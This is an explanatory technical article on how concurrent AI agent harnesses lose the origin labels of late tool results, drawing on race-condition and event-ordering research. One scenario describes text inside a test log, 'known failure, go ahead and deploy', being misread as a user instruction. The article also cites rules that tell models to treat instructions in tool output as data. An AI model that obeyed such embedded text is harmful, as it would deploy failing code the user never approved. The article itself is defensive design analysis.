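# Asynchronous tool results and lost provenance in concurrent AI agent harnesses

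## What is a tool result, and which labels record where it came from?

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary program that carries out actions for it, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web. The model only produces text. The program, which developers call a harness, also keeps the record of the conversation and determines what text the model gets next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, uses "harness" for the layer that supplies the tools and manages the model's context.

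The simplest harnesses run one action at a time and make the model wait for it. Many now run slow actions in the background while the model continues working. The result then arrives late, out of order, or after the files it describes have changed. Even an accurate result can cause a mistake if it lacks provenance, a record of which action produced it, for whom, and when. The failures that follow closely resemble ones that programmers of concurrent systems have worked on for decades.

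### The harness loop

A model starts an action by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The output that comes back is the tool result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop in five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each tool and packages the output as a tool result.
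4. The harness sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without asking for a tool.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same cycle. In both, the model proposes actions and other software carries them out. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build a harness around this separation, in which the host program decides which of the model's proposals to carry out.

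The fourth step matters most here because the model has only the transcript, the ordered list of messages sent to it, to work from. Anthropic explains that the model never receives a tool's code, only the description of its inputs and the result the program returned. A harness may record a test run's process number, its start time and the exact revision of the code it tested. If the harness writes only "all tests passed" into the transcript, the model receives none of those details.

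A tool result often needs only a few words, because its position in the transcript provides most of the information that a label would otherwise have to record. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model calls the shell to run the tests and gets back three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and sees all three pass. Then it replies in plain text and the loop ends. Each result comes directly after its call, and nothing changes the code while the tests are running, unless a person happens to be editing the same file.

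### Waiting and not waiting

Tool use is synchronous when the model waits for the result before it continues, as in the example above. It is concurrent when the harness runs several calls at the same time, though the model may still wait for all of them to return. In background tool use, the harness immediately returns a receipt, typically a job number, and the model continues without waiting for the real output, which arrives later.

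According to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a normal tool call pauses the model's turn, while a call to a tool that the developer has marked as asynchronous lets the model continue. The developer's program still runs the job and must send the output in a later request. Harnesses differ in how they deliver that output.

A job's completion is therefore a separate event from the model learning about it, and a completed job may still have failed. Docker's *Background Agents Tool*, the manual for a feature that delegates work to helper agents, warns that its "all done" flag means only that every job has exited, and that developers should check each job's status before doing anything that depends on that job.

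An event loop is a program that waits for events, such as a keystroke, a network reply or a finished process, and runs the code registered for each one in turn. A harness built on an event loop handles completions in the order they arrive, which may differ from the order in which the model made the calls.

Tools that run at the same time can conflict when they touch the same files. Anthropic says that in its software kit for building agents, read-only tools can run concurrently, while tools that change state, including file edits and shell commands, run in sequence to avoid conflicts. Running calls in sequence doesn't prevent conflicts with a background command, because its call ends as soon as the job number comes back. The next edit can then begin while the tests are still running.

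### Four questions about a result

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys the research on recording what agents do. It defines execution provenance as a typed graph of an entire agent run, covering documents, tool calls, memory items, claims and the relations among them. A single tool result needs a smaller record that contains the answers to four questions. Any field that holds part of an answer is an origin label.

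The call ID records which call a result belongs to. In Anthropic's format, each call has a unique ID that its result must repeat, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies. OpenAI's format works the same way. Background jobs often have a second identifier. In the pattern OpenAI recommends for letting a model wait on selected jobs, the model gives each job a short name, and the program keeps a table linking that name to the original call ID and the running job. Each name must stay unique for the whole conversation, even after its job finishes.

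A session ID records which session a result belongs to, and a task ID records which task when one session handles several. Neither company's ordinary result format has a field for either. The session is implied by the conversation the harness puts the result into, so a harness with forty open conversations has to route each result correctly itself. The call ID doesn't always identify the session. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, a user can fork a session, which copies its history under a new session ID. If a job started before the fork, its call appears in both transcripts, so the call ID alone doesn't identify which session should get the result.

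A message's role is the field that marks its author, and OpenAI lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A trust label determines whether the model may treat the text as an instruction or only as data. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, links the two. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which settles conflicts between instructions from different sources. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the 2024 version, which by default required the model to assume that tool output contained untrusted data and to treat any instructions inside it as information.

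A message's role does not always show where its content came from. Anthropic's API puts tool results in messages with the role "user". Only the content block's type distinguishes a test log from text the user typed, so a harness that keeps the role but flattens the block into plain text loses the distinction. OpenAI's Chat Completions API has a separate "tool" role for tool results. Anthropic also adds a trust label to reports from helper agents, in the form of a header telling the model that any instructions or claims of approval in the report are the helper's own and carry no authority from the user.

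A **state version** records which state of the world a result describes. It is a counter that rises whenever a resource changes. For code, the identifier of a saved revision serves the same purpose. Again, neither result format has a field for it. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's coding agent is a note that the harness adds to the conversation when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk. This helps with files, but it does not obviously help with a test run that read those files.

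A model can sometimes infer which version of the code the tests ran on. If the call that started the tests comes before the edit in the transcript, the tests presumably ran on the old code. But the transcript only shows when the run began. A test runner that loads files as it goes can load only part of an edit, and then its result applies to neither version.

### Two test runs

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to deploy its work if the tests pass. The agent starts test run A in the background on version 1 of the code. A loads everything it needs and settles in for a few minutes. Meanwhile the agent notices something to improve, edits the code to version 2 and starts test run B. A passes. B fails. With nothing lost, the record looks like this:

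| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | call A | call B |
| Session | the user's session | the user's session |
| Role and trust | tool output, data only | tool output, data only |
| State version | version 1 | version 2 |
| Outcome | passed | failed |

The agent should not deploy, because version 2 is the code that would go out and B, the only run that tested it, failed. If A's pass arrives first, the agent should wait for B. A's result is still useful because it suggests that the edit introduced the fault. The agent could reasonably offer to deploy version 1 instead, but the user should decide, since they presumably wanted the finished work.

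Now take the labels away one at a time.

Without call IDs, the agent must guess which outcome belongs to which call, and the obvious guess is to match the first outcome to the first call. B crashes within seconds while A runs the full suite, so B's failure arrives first and the agent attributes it to version 1. When A's pass arrives, the agent attributes it to version 2 and deploys that version, even though it was the one that failed.

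The session label can fail when the work is split between two sessions. Suppose one session starts A on version 1, while a second makes the edit, starts B and holds the instruction to deploy. Both sessions name their first job "tests_1", which OpenAI's rule permits because names must be unique only within a conversation. If the harness delivers A's completion to the second session, the agent there receives "tests_1 passed", the message it was waiting for, and deploys while B is still running.

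A wrong trust label causes a different problem. B's output is a long log that contains a failed payment test and, a few lines later, a developer's old comment from the test code that says "known failure, go ahead and deploy." In a tool result, the agent has no reason to treat that comment as an instruction. But if the harness writes the log into the transcript as a user message, the comment looks like a new instruction from the user, the only person entitled to waive the tests. The agent may then deploy even though the log shows the failed test.

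The last label is the state version. The agent knows that the pass came from A, that A belongs to this session and that the text is tool output, but the result isn't labeled with version 1. It arrives after the edit, while B is still running, and the agent assumes that the newest test result applies to the current code. Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the agent can continue, makes this mistake easier to make. The summary is likely to keep a line like "Ran the tests, all passed" but may well leave out the order of the call and the edit.

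Every test outcome in these four cases was correct. Three of the cases are clear examples of misbinding, in which a correct, unaltered result ends up in a context where it is not valid. Checking the output for errors or tampering would not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues note that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. A's pass influences the decision to deploy version 2 but could not justify it. If A had finished before the edit and B had been the slower run, pairing results by order would have given the right answer. This dependence on uncontrolled order makes the problem a race condition.

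The labels overlap. If each outcome had arrived as "version 1 passed" or "version 2 failed", an attentive agent would have avoided the stale pass, the mix-up of calls and the misrouted session. It would still have mistaken the log for the user's words. The state version therefore prevents more of the errors in this example than any other label, but it is one of the two labels that neither company's result format has a field for.

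Missing labels also make failures harder to investigate. One threat that Jin and colleagues list is a host that cannot determine which tool call or decision caused a failure. Someone investigating the bad deployment would find a passing test run and an instruction to deploy if the tests passed.

### Background work as the default

A few design choices make the two-run situation common in current harnesses. According to Anthropic, when the model in Claude Code starts a helper agent from the main conversation, the helper runs in the background unless the user configures it otherwise. By default, up to 20 helpers can run at once, and their reports arrive as notifications in a later turn. Anthropic also describes a built-in command that has the model split a large change among 5 to 30 helpers, each with its own copy of the code.

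Shell commands can also run in the background. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists test runners among the commands that commonly do. It also says that when a foreground command reaches its time limit, the harness normally moves it to the background instead of stopping it. So run A can become asynchronous just because it is slow, even if nobody chose to run it that way.

Other companies have built similar features. OpenAI lists asynchronous tool calling among the new features of GPT-6 and leaves the developer's program to manage the pending work. Cognition offers foreground and background helpers in its coding agent, Devin. Docker lets one agent send jobs to several others and collect the results later, but warns that this doesn't keep their files separate, so coding agents working at the same time still need separate workspaces. In the toolkit from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers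 access to many models, a background tool that finishes within a time limit (250 milliseconds by default) returns its result like any synchronous call. A slower one leaves a placeholder, and its result enters the conversation later. The same tool with the same inputs can therefore return its result either way, depending on how busy the machine is.

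## How does a late result get back into the conversation?

When a tool result arrives late, the harness has to choose where in the transcript to put it and what to write around it. These choices determine which origin labels reach the model. The natural place for the result is next to the call that produced it, which OpenAI now supports. Elsewhere, the harness often has to close the call before the result exists, so the result arrives as a different kind of message.

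### On the original call ID

OpenAI's asynchronous tool calling works with GPT-6 Astra and later models, and it leaves a call open until the output is ready. OpenAI illustrates it with an agent that compares the prices of a widget and a gadget:

1. The developer sets `async: true` in the definition of the price-lookup tool and adds an input called `task_handle`, for a name that the model will choose.
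2. The model calls the tool twice and names the jobs `widget_price_1` and `gadget_price_1`. Each call also has its own call ID.
3. The developer's program starts both jobs and enters each handle in its registry, next to the call ID and the job.
4. The model works on something else. When it needs the prices, it calls a wait tool, an ordinary synchronous tool that the developer writes, and lists the two handles.
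5. The program waits for those two jobs. It sends each price on the call ID of its own lookup, and only then sends a status on the wait call's ID.

In the last step, the prices have to be in the transcript before the wait status, because the model can go on once it receives that status. The wait tool returns only the status. If it also returned the prices, both prices would arrive under a single call ID, and the model would have to use the text to tell them apart.

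The registry has to last for the whole conversation to enforce the rule against reusing handles. Suppose the agent looks up the widget's price in the morning and again in the afternoon, using the same handle both times. The two calls would have different call IDs, but the model uses the handle to specify which job to wait for. A wait for the afternoon lookup could return at once because the morning's job is already complete, and the model would compare prices using the old figure.

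Other turns can take place while a job runs. The program must then continue from the latest response but keep the original call ID. The output is linked to a session only through the conversation that the program continues. A late output keeps its author label because it has the same type as one that arrives on time. A developer who wants to include a state version has to write it into the output. OpenAI's example repeats the task handle there.

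The model can use the same mechanism to ask the user a question while it keeps working. The answer comes back as tool output on the question's call ID, and OpenAI tells developers not to close the call early with a note that the question is on the screen. This ties the answer to the question, but it labels the user's own words as tool output, so a harness that treated all tool output as untrusted data would discount them.

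### A placeholder, then a notification

Many harnesses can't leave a tool call open. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's guide to handling tool calls requires each result to come immediately after its call, with no message in between. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* specifies one result for every call, and the November version of the guide still has an example in which the API rejects a message that puts text before the result. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as part of the standard protocol for models that call tools.

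A test run that takes four minutes can't meet this rule, so the harness answers the call with a receipt and delivers the output later. In Anthropic's format, the transcript then grows like this:

1. An assistant message contains the call to the test runner, with call ID A.
2. A user-role message contains a tool-result block on call ID A. Its text reports that the tests have started as job 7.
3. Several more messages follow, in which the model edits a file.
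4. The tests finish, and the harness adds a user-role message of plain text, reporting that job 7 has finished and all tests passed.
5. The model responds to the new message.

The receipt gets all the proper labels and the real output gets almost none. Call ID A went to the receipt in step 2, and the plain text in step 4 has no field for a call ID. Only the words "job 7", which the harness wrote in both places, connect the outcome to the call. If the harness had written "all tests passed" and nothing else, the model would have to guess. That message also lacks the tool-result block type, so it looks the same as something the user typed. (How models respond to that is a matter for a later section.)

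This seems to be the main structural cause of label loss in current harnesses. Even a harness that follows the API's rules exactly will deliver the output without its call ID, unless its developer adds an identifier to the text.

Each way around the problem has a drawback. The harness can't send a second result on call ID A, because that result would not come immediately after the call. It could replace the receipt with the real output, which would restore the call ID and the block type. But the transcript would then show the model receiving the result and continuing as if it were still waiting. Newer models also make this kind of editing harder. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 fail if a program edits an earlier message and then sends back a later thinking block, which is a record of the model's reasoning.

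A harness could also put its notices in system messages, which would keep them separate from the user's messages. Anthropic has allowed system messages in the middle of a conversation on several models since July 2026. This works for a bare notice that job 7 has finished, but it's a worse way to deliver the job's output, because a system message normally has more authority than a user message, and a test log should have no authority.

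The harness often has better labels for a result than the ones it gives the model. HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.SystemMessage.TaskNotification*, the documentation for a third-party library that controls Claude Code, lists the fields in the event that Claude Code emits when a background task ends. They include a task ID, a session ID, a status, a summary, the path of the output file and, optionally, the ID of the original call. The event goes to the software running Claude Code, and the harness may drop the call and session IDs when it turns the event into text for the model.

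A partial fix is to include only the output's file path in the notice. The model can then read the file with an ordinary synchronous call, and the log enters the transcript marked as a tool result. Its call ID is that of the file read rather than the test run, but the log can't be mistaken for the user's words.

OpenRouter's toolkit preserves more of the link between a call and its late result than a plain notice does. Its placeholder contains a task ID, and the later output arrives in a message with its own type, `tool_task_result`. Developers must declare the output's format in advance because the toolkit has to check the output without access to the original call. Each task can finish only once, so if an outside service reports the same completion twice, the second report causes an error instead of a duplicate result.

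A model using OpenRouter's toolkit may also finish its answer while jobs are still running. By default, the toolkit waits for the jobs, then gives the model extra turns, without tools, to work the results into its answer. Developers can instead have the toolkit cancel the jobs, or return the answer immediately and let the jobs run. If the jobs are left running, the model never gets their results, and the toolkit keeps those results only if the developer has set up storage.

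Some jobs finish outside the harness. A legal review might take days, and OpenRouter's toolkit lets another process report the outcome when it is ready. The toolkit then inserts the reported value into the conversation, where the model treats it as a tool result. OpenRouter warns developers to authenticate whoever sends the report, since the toolkit can't. The tool-result label therefore shows which function the value passed through, but how reliably it indicates the value's author depends on that authentication.

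### Polling a task object

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched two years ago, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside servers that provide tools. Its design for slow jobs is called Tasks. The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, moved Tasks out of the experimental core and into an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tasks became generally available in Claude in November, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026).

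In this design, the server decides whether a call becomes a background job. The harness, acting as the client, declares with each request that it can handle tasks. *Tasks*, the specification for this Model Context Protocol extension, gives an example in which the client sends a tool call as request 2. The server replies with a task object that contains a task ID, the status "working", a creation time and a suggested interval between polls. It must not send this reply until the task can be looked up, so a client that later finds the task missing can rule out that it has not appeared yet. The client then polls for the task's status, starting with request 3. The reply to request 8 has the status "completed" and contains exactly the result that the original call would have returned. A server may also push updates, each with the complete task object, so that the client doesn't need to poll.

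The final result therefore answers request 8, although the original call was request 2. The task object has no field for the original request, the tool's name or its inputs, so only the client's own records connect the two. The maintainers advise clients to save task IDs to durable storage so that they can resume polling after a crash. A client also needs to save which call each ID belongs to, because with the IDs alone it could collect every result and still not know which call each one answered.

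Cancelling a task creates a smaller version of the same problem. A cancellation is only a signal, so the server may finish the work anyway, while the client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. If the client is also subscribed to updates, it could receive a completed result for a task it no longer has a record of, and the safe response is to discard it.

The design has changed most in how it handles sessions. The July specification removed them at the protocol level, so every request must now include its own identifying information. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains how this affected tasks. In the experimental version, a client could ask a server for a list of tasks, and the server had to make sure that each client saw only its own. Many servers can't reliably identify the caller, and they could no longer use sessions to separate one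 client's tasks from another's. *Tasks Extension* therefore removes the list, requires task IDs that nobody can guess, and has servers check permission on every request about a task. On a server that can't identify its callers, the task ID is the only protection, so anyone who has it can collect the result.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend that applications needing continuity between calls use an explicit handle, which a tool creates and the model passes back as an input. They report that this works better than session state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. Their report is decent evidence for putting origin labels in the transcript as well as in the harness's private records, though they give no figures.

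The design protects the author label in one respect. A server can use a task to ask the user for information partway through a job, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires the client to treat that request exactly as it would treat one sent directly: "A task is not a higher-trust channel." The creation and update times also give a rough hint about state. They could show that a job started before an edit, but they don't identify the version of the code it read.

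MCP governs only the path from the server to the harness. A harness can do all the polling itself and show the model nothing until the final result arrives. The model's context then contains an ordinary synchronous call, with the result next to it under the same call ID. If the harness lets the model continue before the result arrives, it must deliver the result by one of the other methods. With the placeholder method, a result that travelled from the server under a unique task ID can lose its link to the call when the harness passes it to the model.

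### Interrupts, futures and shared memory

Researchers have tried designs that change how the model runs, or what it can do with a result that doesn't exist yet. An early one was AsyncLM, introduced by Gim and colleagues in 2024. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a design in which the model can keep reasoning while its calls run, and the harness can insert each result into the model's context as soon as the tool finishes. This resembles a hardware interrupt, in which a device interrupts a processor's work to signal that it has finished.

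Hooper and colleagues extend the idea to assistants that have to respond in real time. The model numbers each tool call. When the output arrives, the harness stops the model mid-sentence, inserts the output between tags with the same number, and lets the model continue. New user input goes between a different pair of tags, so the tags show which call produced an output and whether text came from a tool or the user. The method made agents on existing cloud models 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

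However, the model can also revise a call by issuing a new one with the same number, which is the opposite of OpenAI's rule about handles. Say a user asks for flights to Boston and then corrects it to Austin, and the model reissues call 3 with the new city. If the Boston flights came back late, they would also be numbered 3 and look like the answer for Austin. To prevent this, the harness discards any result of the replaced call that it hasn't yet inserted, and tells the model that it has done so. If the harness missed such a result, the number wouldn't show that it came from the replaced call. It would if each revision got a new number, because the late result would still have the old one.

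Feng and colleagues object to designs in which the model keeps working while calls are in progress. They argue that these designs depart from the standard protocol, often require changes to the model, and leave the model to judge whether a new call is safe while others are unfinished. Their system, AsyncFC, uses futures instead. A future is an object that stands in for a value a program hasn't computed yet. When the model calls a tool, AsyncFC immediately returns a future's identifier as the result, which satisfies the pairing rule. The model can use that identifier as an input to another call. The harness holds the second call until the first one finishes, then fills in the real value.

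This is a strong form of provenance for results that go straight into other calls, because the model never copies the value and so can't copy the wrong one. When the model needs to read a value itself, AsyncFC inserts a message that pairs the future's identifier with the output. This keeps the link to the call, but the message has the user role, so the author label is lost, as it is with an ordinary notification. Reports of failed calls also arrive in user messages.

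The gain in speed explains why developers accept these complications. Feng and colleagues give the theoretical maximum speedup as

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tools}}}{\max(T_{\text{model}},\ T_{\text{path}})}$$

where $T_{\text{model}}$ is the time the model spends generating text, $T_{\text{tools}}$ is the total running time of all the tools, and $T_{\text{path}}$ is the running time of the longest chain of calls that depend on one another. If the model generates text for 60 seconds and the tools take 90 seconds, of which 60 are in one chain, the task takes 150 seconds when the model waits and could take 60 when it doesn't, a speedup of 2.5. In practice AsyncFC was 1.4 times faster on a standard set of coding tasks and 1.26 times faster on web searches, without losing accuracy.

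AsyncFC also lets a developer declare which resources each tool reads and writes, and its scheduler runs two calls at the same time only if they don't conflict. It assumes that a tool with no declaration might read and write everything, so by default the tools run one at a time, in the order the model called them. In the example of the two test runs, the edit would have to wait for run A to finish, so the order of the calls would show that A's pass belongs to version 1, even though no label records the version. This waiting loses some of the time saved by running calls concurrently. The guarantee can also fail if a developer wrongly declares that the test runner reads nothing, or if a person changes the file in an editor that the scheduler doesn't control.

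*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) describes AsyncLLM, a system in which concurrent parts of an agent read each other's memory instead of exchanging messages. AsyncLLM runs several copies of a model as coroutines, which can pause and resume. Each copy writes to its own block of memory, which holds the model's internal state for the text so far, and a developer chooses which blocks each copy can read. In one example, a "thinker" reasons about a problem while a "writer" summarizes its progress for the user. The thinker signals only that it has finished a paragraph, and the writer reads the reasoning directly from the thinker's block as it grows.

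This method has no completion message that could lose its labels, but it has no standard labels either. The engine records which copy wrote which block, but whether that information is available to the model depends on the text the developer inserts. Yakushev and colleagues point out that when several copies read one another's blocks while writing, the resulting memory is not equivalent to that of any sequential run. Someone investigating a mistake would therefore need more than an ordered transcript to reconstruct what happened; they would also need a log of how much of each block existed at each moment. The method needs access to the model's internal memory, so for now it suits people who run open models themselves. Yakushev and colleagues used it with Qwen models for live video, video games and system monitoring, without training the models for those tasks.

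The table compares the designs on the four parts of provenance. It assumes that the harness adds nothing to the output beyond what each design requires.

| Design | Which call | Which task or session | Which author | Which state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late result on the original call ID | Kept | Implied by the conversation that the program continues | Kept as tool output | None |
| Placeholder, then notification | Lost unless the text names the job | Implied by the conversation | Often lost, since the output has the user role | None |
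| MCP task, from server to harness | Only in the client's records | Task ID, but no session | Kept as a tool result | Start and update times |
| In-context interrupt | Kept by number, which the model may reuse | Implied by the conversation | Kept by tags in the text | None |
| Future (AsyncFC) | Kept by the future's identifier | Implied by the conversation | Lost, since the output has the user role | No label, but the scheduler can preserve the order |
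| Shared memory (AsyncLLM) | None | The engine tracks each block's writer | Only if the developer adds it | None |

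## Which ideas from race and event-ordering research describe these failures?

Concurrent programs and distributed systems had most of the failures that lost labels cause long before language models existed. Research on those systems defines the failures precisely, gives some evidence about which faults are common, and provides a method for working out whether a result could reflect a particular change. It helps less when text is attributed to the wrong author, because that fault doesn't depend on timing.

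### Data races, atomicity violations and order violations

A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time. A data race occurs when two threads access the same piece of memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing coordinates the two accesses. "Data race" is narrower than "race condition", which covers any fault that depends on an uncontrolled order of events.

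In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) sorted 105 real concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice by what the programmer had intended but failed to enforce. They did not count data races as a type of bug because some are harmless, such as when one thread keeps reading a flag until another thread sets it, and a program with no data races can still have concurrency bugs.

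An atomicity violation occurs when another operation runs in the middle of a group of operations that the programmer meant to run as a unit. In one MySQL bug, a thread checks that a value exists, a second thread deletes it, and the program crashes when the first thread tries to use it.

In an order violation, one operation should always come before another, but nothing enforces the order. In one Mozilla bug, a thread starts an asynchronous read, sets a flag to show that the read is pending, and waits for the flag to clear. When the read finishes, another thread clears the flag. If the read is very fast, the second thread clears the flag before the first has set it. The first thread then sets it and waits forever.

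A harness that starts a job before registering it has the same bug, because a fast job can finish before the registry has an entry for it. The Model Context Protocol prevents one version of this bug by requiring that clients be able to look up a task before the server announces it.

Of the 105 bugs, 74 were not deadlocks (threads waiting for one another forever). Lu and colleagues classified 51 of these as atomicity violations and 24 as order violations, with three in both groups and two in neither. Developers fixed only 20 of the 74 by adding or changing locks. A lock lets only one thread at a time use a resource, but it doesn't determine which thread goes first.

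A third of the 74 bugs involved more than one variable. Mozilla, for example, kept a piece of text, a starting position and a length in three separate variables, and a thread that read them in the middle of an update could get an inconsistent combination. A test run has the same problem with files when it loads some of an edit's changes but not the rest.

Both definitions depend on what the programmer intended, which makes them harder to apply to agents. In the example of the two test runs, testing a version and deploying that same version should form a unit. That rule comes from the user's request to deploy if the tests pass, and from the model's interpretation of it, rather than from a programmer.

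### Time of check to time of use

A TOCTOU flaw can be thought of as an atomicity violation in which the first operation is a check. According to Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, it occurs when a program checks for some characteristic of an object and then acts as if the characteristic still holds when it doesn't. Their main example is a Unix program that runs with an administrator's privileges and saves data to a file for an ordinary user:

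1. The program checks whether the user is allowed to write to `/tmp/X`, and the user is.
2. An attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a link with the same name to the system's password file.
3. The program opens `/tmp/X` with its own privileges, and the user can now write to the password file.

The check in step 1 gave the right answer, but about a different file. Bishop and Dilger classify this as a binding flaw, because the programmer wrongly assumed that a name would stay bound to the same object. Unix looks up a path again each time a program uses it. A file descriptor, the number a program gets when it opens a file, refers directly to the file, so another process can't redirect it.

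An agent that deploys "the code" after run A passes makes the same mistake. The phrase referred to version 1 when the tests began but refers to version 2 when the agent deploys. A saved revision's identifier works more like a file descriptor, because it still refers to version 1 after later edits.

According to Bishop and Dilger, an exploitable flaw requires an interval between a check and the action that relies on it, and an attacker who can change something relevant during that interval. An agent can cause the same problem without an attacker by editing the code while it waits for test results. The interval can last as long as the test run and the model's reasoning combined.

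Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about multi-agent systems, that these faults are so common because models think slowly. A model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a tool often takes milliseconds, so other agents have time to change something the model has already read. In their example, one agent reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls `f_A`. Meanwhile, another agent renames `f_A` to `func_A`. Each agent does its own job correctly, but the combined program is broken. This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that has since changed.

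Some evidence suggests that faults like this matter in practice. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system that scored 63.3% when its agents worked in separate copies of the files and 55.5% when they didn't. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they were isolated. Yang and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute an entire category of failures, "inter-agent misalignment", to stale reads and inconsistent state, because agents can also misunderstand each other when the state hasn't changed.

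### Happens-before and vector clocks

To tell whether a result is stale, a harness has to know whether the run could have seen a given change. Arrival times don't answer this question, and neither do finishing times. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, addressed the problem for networks of computers by defining an order that uses no physical clocks. He treated each process as a sequence of events, with the sending and receiving of messages among them. Event $a$ happens before event $b$, written $a \rightarrow b$, in three cases:

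1. $a$ and $b$ are in the same process, and $a$ comes first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is the receipt of that message.
3. There is a third event $c$ such that $a \rightarrow c$ and $c \rightarrow b$.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, even if a wall clock would show one of them an hour earlier. The relation $a \rightarrow b$ can also be read as "$a$ could have influenced $b$." It is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of events unordered.

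Lamport also introduced logical clocks, which give each event a single number. Every process keeps a counter, each message includes the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that count. If $a \rightarrow b$, then $a$ always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that $a$ happened before $b$. Suppose the harness starts run A at event 1 and edits the code at event 2, while run A counts ten tests as ten events. Run A's last event would be number 11, higher than the edit's number, although neither event happened before the other. Similarly, a message's later position in the transcript doesn't prove that what it reports happened later.

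A vector clock avoids this problem by keeping a separate counter for each process. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races*, describes how race detectors use vector timestamps to record which events in every thread came before a given event. In the version for messages, a process adds one to its own counter at each event. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its other counters that are lower than the sender's. Two timestamps are compared position by position:

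$$V \leq W \iff V_i \leq W_i \text{ for every process } i$$

One event happens before another exactly when its timestamp is less than or equal to the other's in every position and the two timestamps differ.

The two test runs need three counters, in the order (harness, run A, run B). To keep the numbers small, each run counts only its finish. The table lists the events in wall-clock order, with run A finishing last.

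| Event | Process | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Start run A on version 1 | Harness | (1,0,0) |
| Edit the code to version 2 | Harness | (2,0,0) |
| Start run B | Harness | (3,0,0) |
| Run B finishes and fails | Run B | (3,0,1) |
| Receive B's failure | Harness | (4,0,1) |
| Run A finishes and passes | Run A | (1,1,0) |
| Receive A's pass | Harness | (5,1,1) |

A's finish is (1,1,0) and the edit is (2,0,0). The edit is higher in the first position and A's finish is higher in the second, so neither timestamp is less than or equal to the other, and the events are concurrent. The record therefore gives no reason to treat A's pass as a verdict on version 2, even though it arrives last. B's finish is (3,0,1), which is at least as high as the edit in every position, so the edit happened before B finished and B's result could reflect it.

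The last line of the table shows how a harness can lose this information. The harness receives A's pass at (5,1,1), after the edit. If the harness labels the result with its arrival time instead of the time the run finished, an old result looks like the newest one.

This method also has a gap, which Lamport illustrated with a telephone call. A person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend, who enters a request on another. The system may put the friend's request first, because the phone call took place outside it. Shared files can cause the same problem. If run A opens a file after the edit, the edit has influenced A, but no message between the harness and the run records this. Developers could close the gap by treating the file system as another process that sends and receives messages. The timestamp of A's finish would then have at least a 2 in its first position. But A might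 have loaded other files before the edit, so this timestamp wouldn't prove that A had tested version 2.

Zhang's paper uses the same order to define a happens-before race as two accesses to the same memory by different threads, where at least one is a write and neither happens before the other. The edit and run A's reading of the code form such a race if we treat files as memory. If A loaded everything before the edit, the race doesn't affect A's result, but harm occurs later when the agent applies that result to version 2.

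When only one agent edits the code, a plain version number is simpler than a vector clock and works just as well. Vector clocks become useful when several agents edit separate copies. Two agents could each turn version 2 into their own version 3, and the number alone would not show that neither had seen the other's work.

### Races on a single thread

Races can occur in an event loop even though it runs all its code on one thread. Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript on servers, uses this design. Its loop finishes each callback, the code registered for an event, before starting the next. Slow operations, such as reading a file, run elsewhere and add an event to the loop's queues when they finish.

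A callback runs without interruption, but other callbacks can run between two callbacks of the same task. *A Comprehensive Study on Real World Concurrency Bugs in Node.js* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2017) describes a bug of this kind in a program called Porybox. To add an item to a user's list, the program reads the list from a database, adds the item and saves the list. If two requests arrive together when the list is empty, both may read it before either one saves. The first request saves a list with only item 1, then the second overwrites it with a list with only item 2, and item 1 is lost. The developers fixed the bug by doing the whole update in a single database operation.

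A harness could lose a tool result the same way. Suppose it keeps each transcript in a database, and two background jobs finish at about the same time. If each callback loads the transcript, adds its result and saves the transcript, the second save can delete the first result without either callback reporting an error.

Wang, Dou and colleagues studied 57 bugs from 53 projects. They classified 65% as atomicity violations, 30% as order violations and 5% as starvation, in which some callbacks keep others from running. About half of the bugs came from misunderstandings of what an asynchronous function guarantees. One developer expected `findOrCreate` to act as a unit, but it ran a search and then a separate creation step. In 40% of the bugs, the operations conflicted over a database or a file instead of a variable in memory. A race detector that monitors only memory would miss these conflicts,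 which matters for agents because they do much of their work on files.

*Node.fz* (Davis, Thekumparampil and Lee, 2017) reports a similar pattern in 12 Node.js bugs, of which nine were atomicity violations and three were order violations. Many of the bugs occurred because programmers wrongly assumed that a chain of callbacks would run without interruption. A blog post about the study on The Morning Paper links this to Lauer and Needham's 1978 proof that thread-based and event-based programs are equivalent, so the bugs of one have counterparts in the other.

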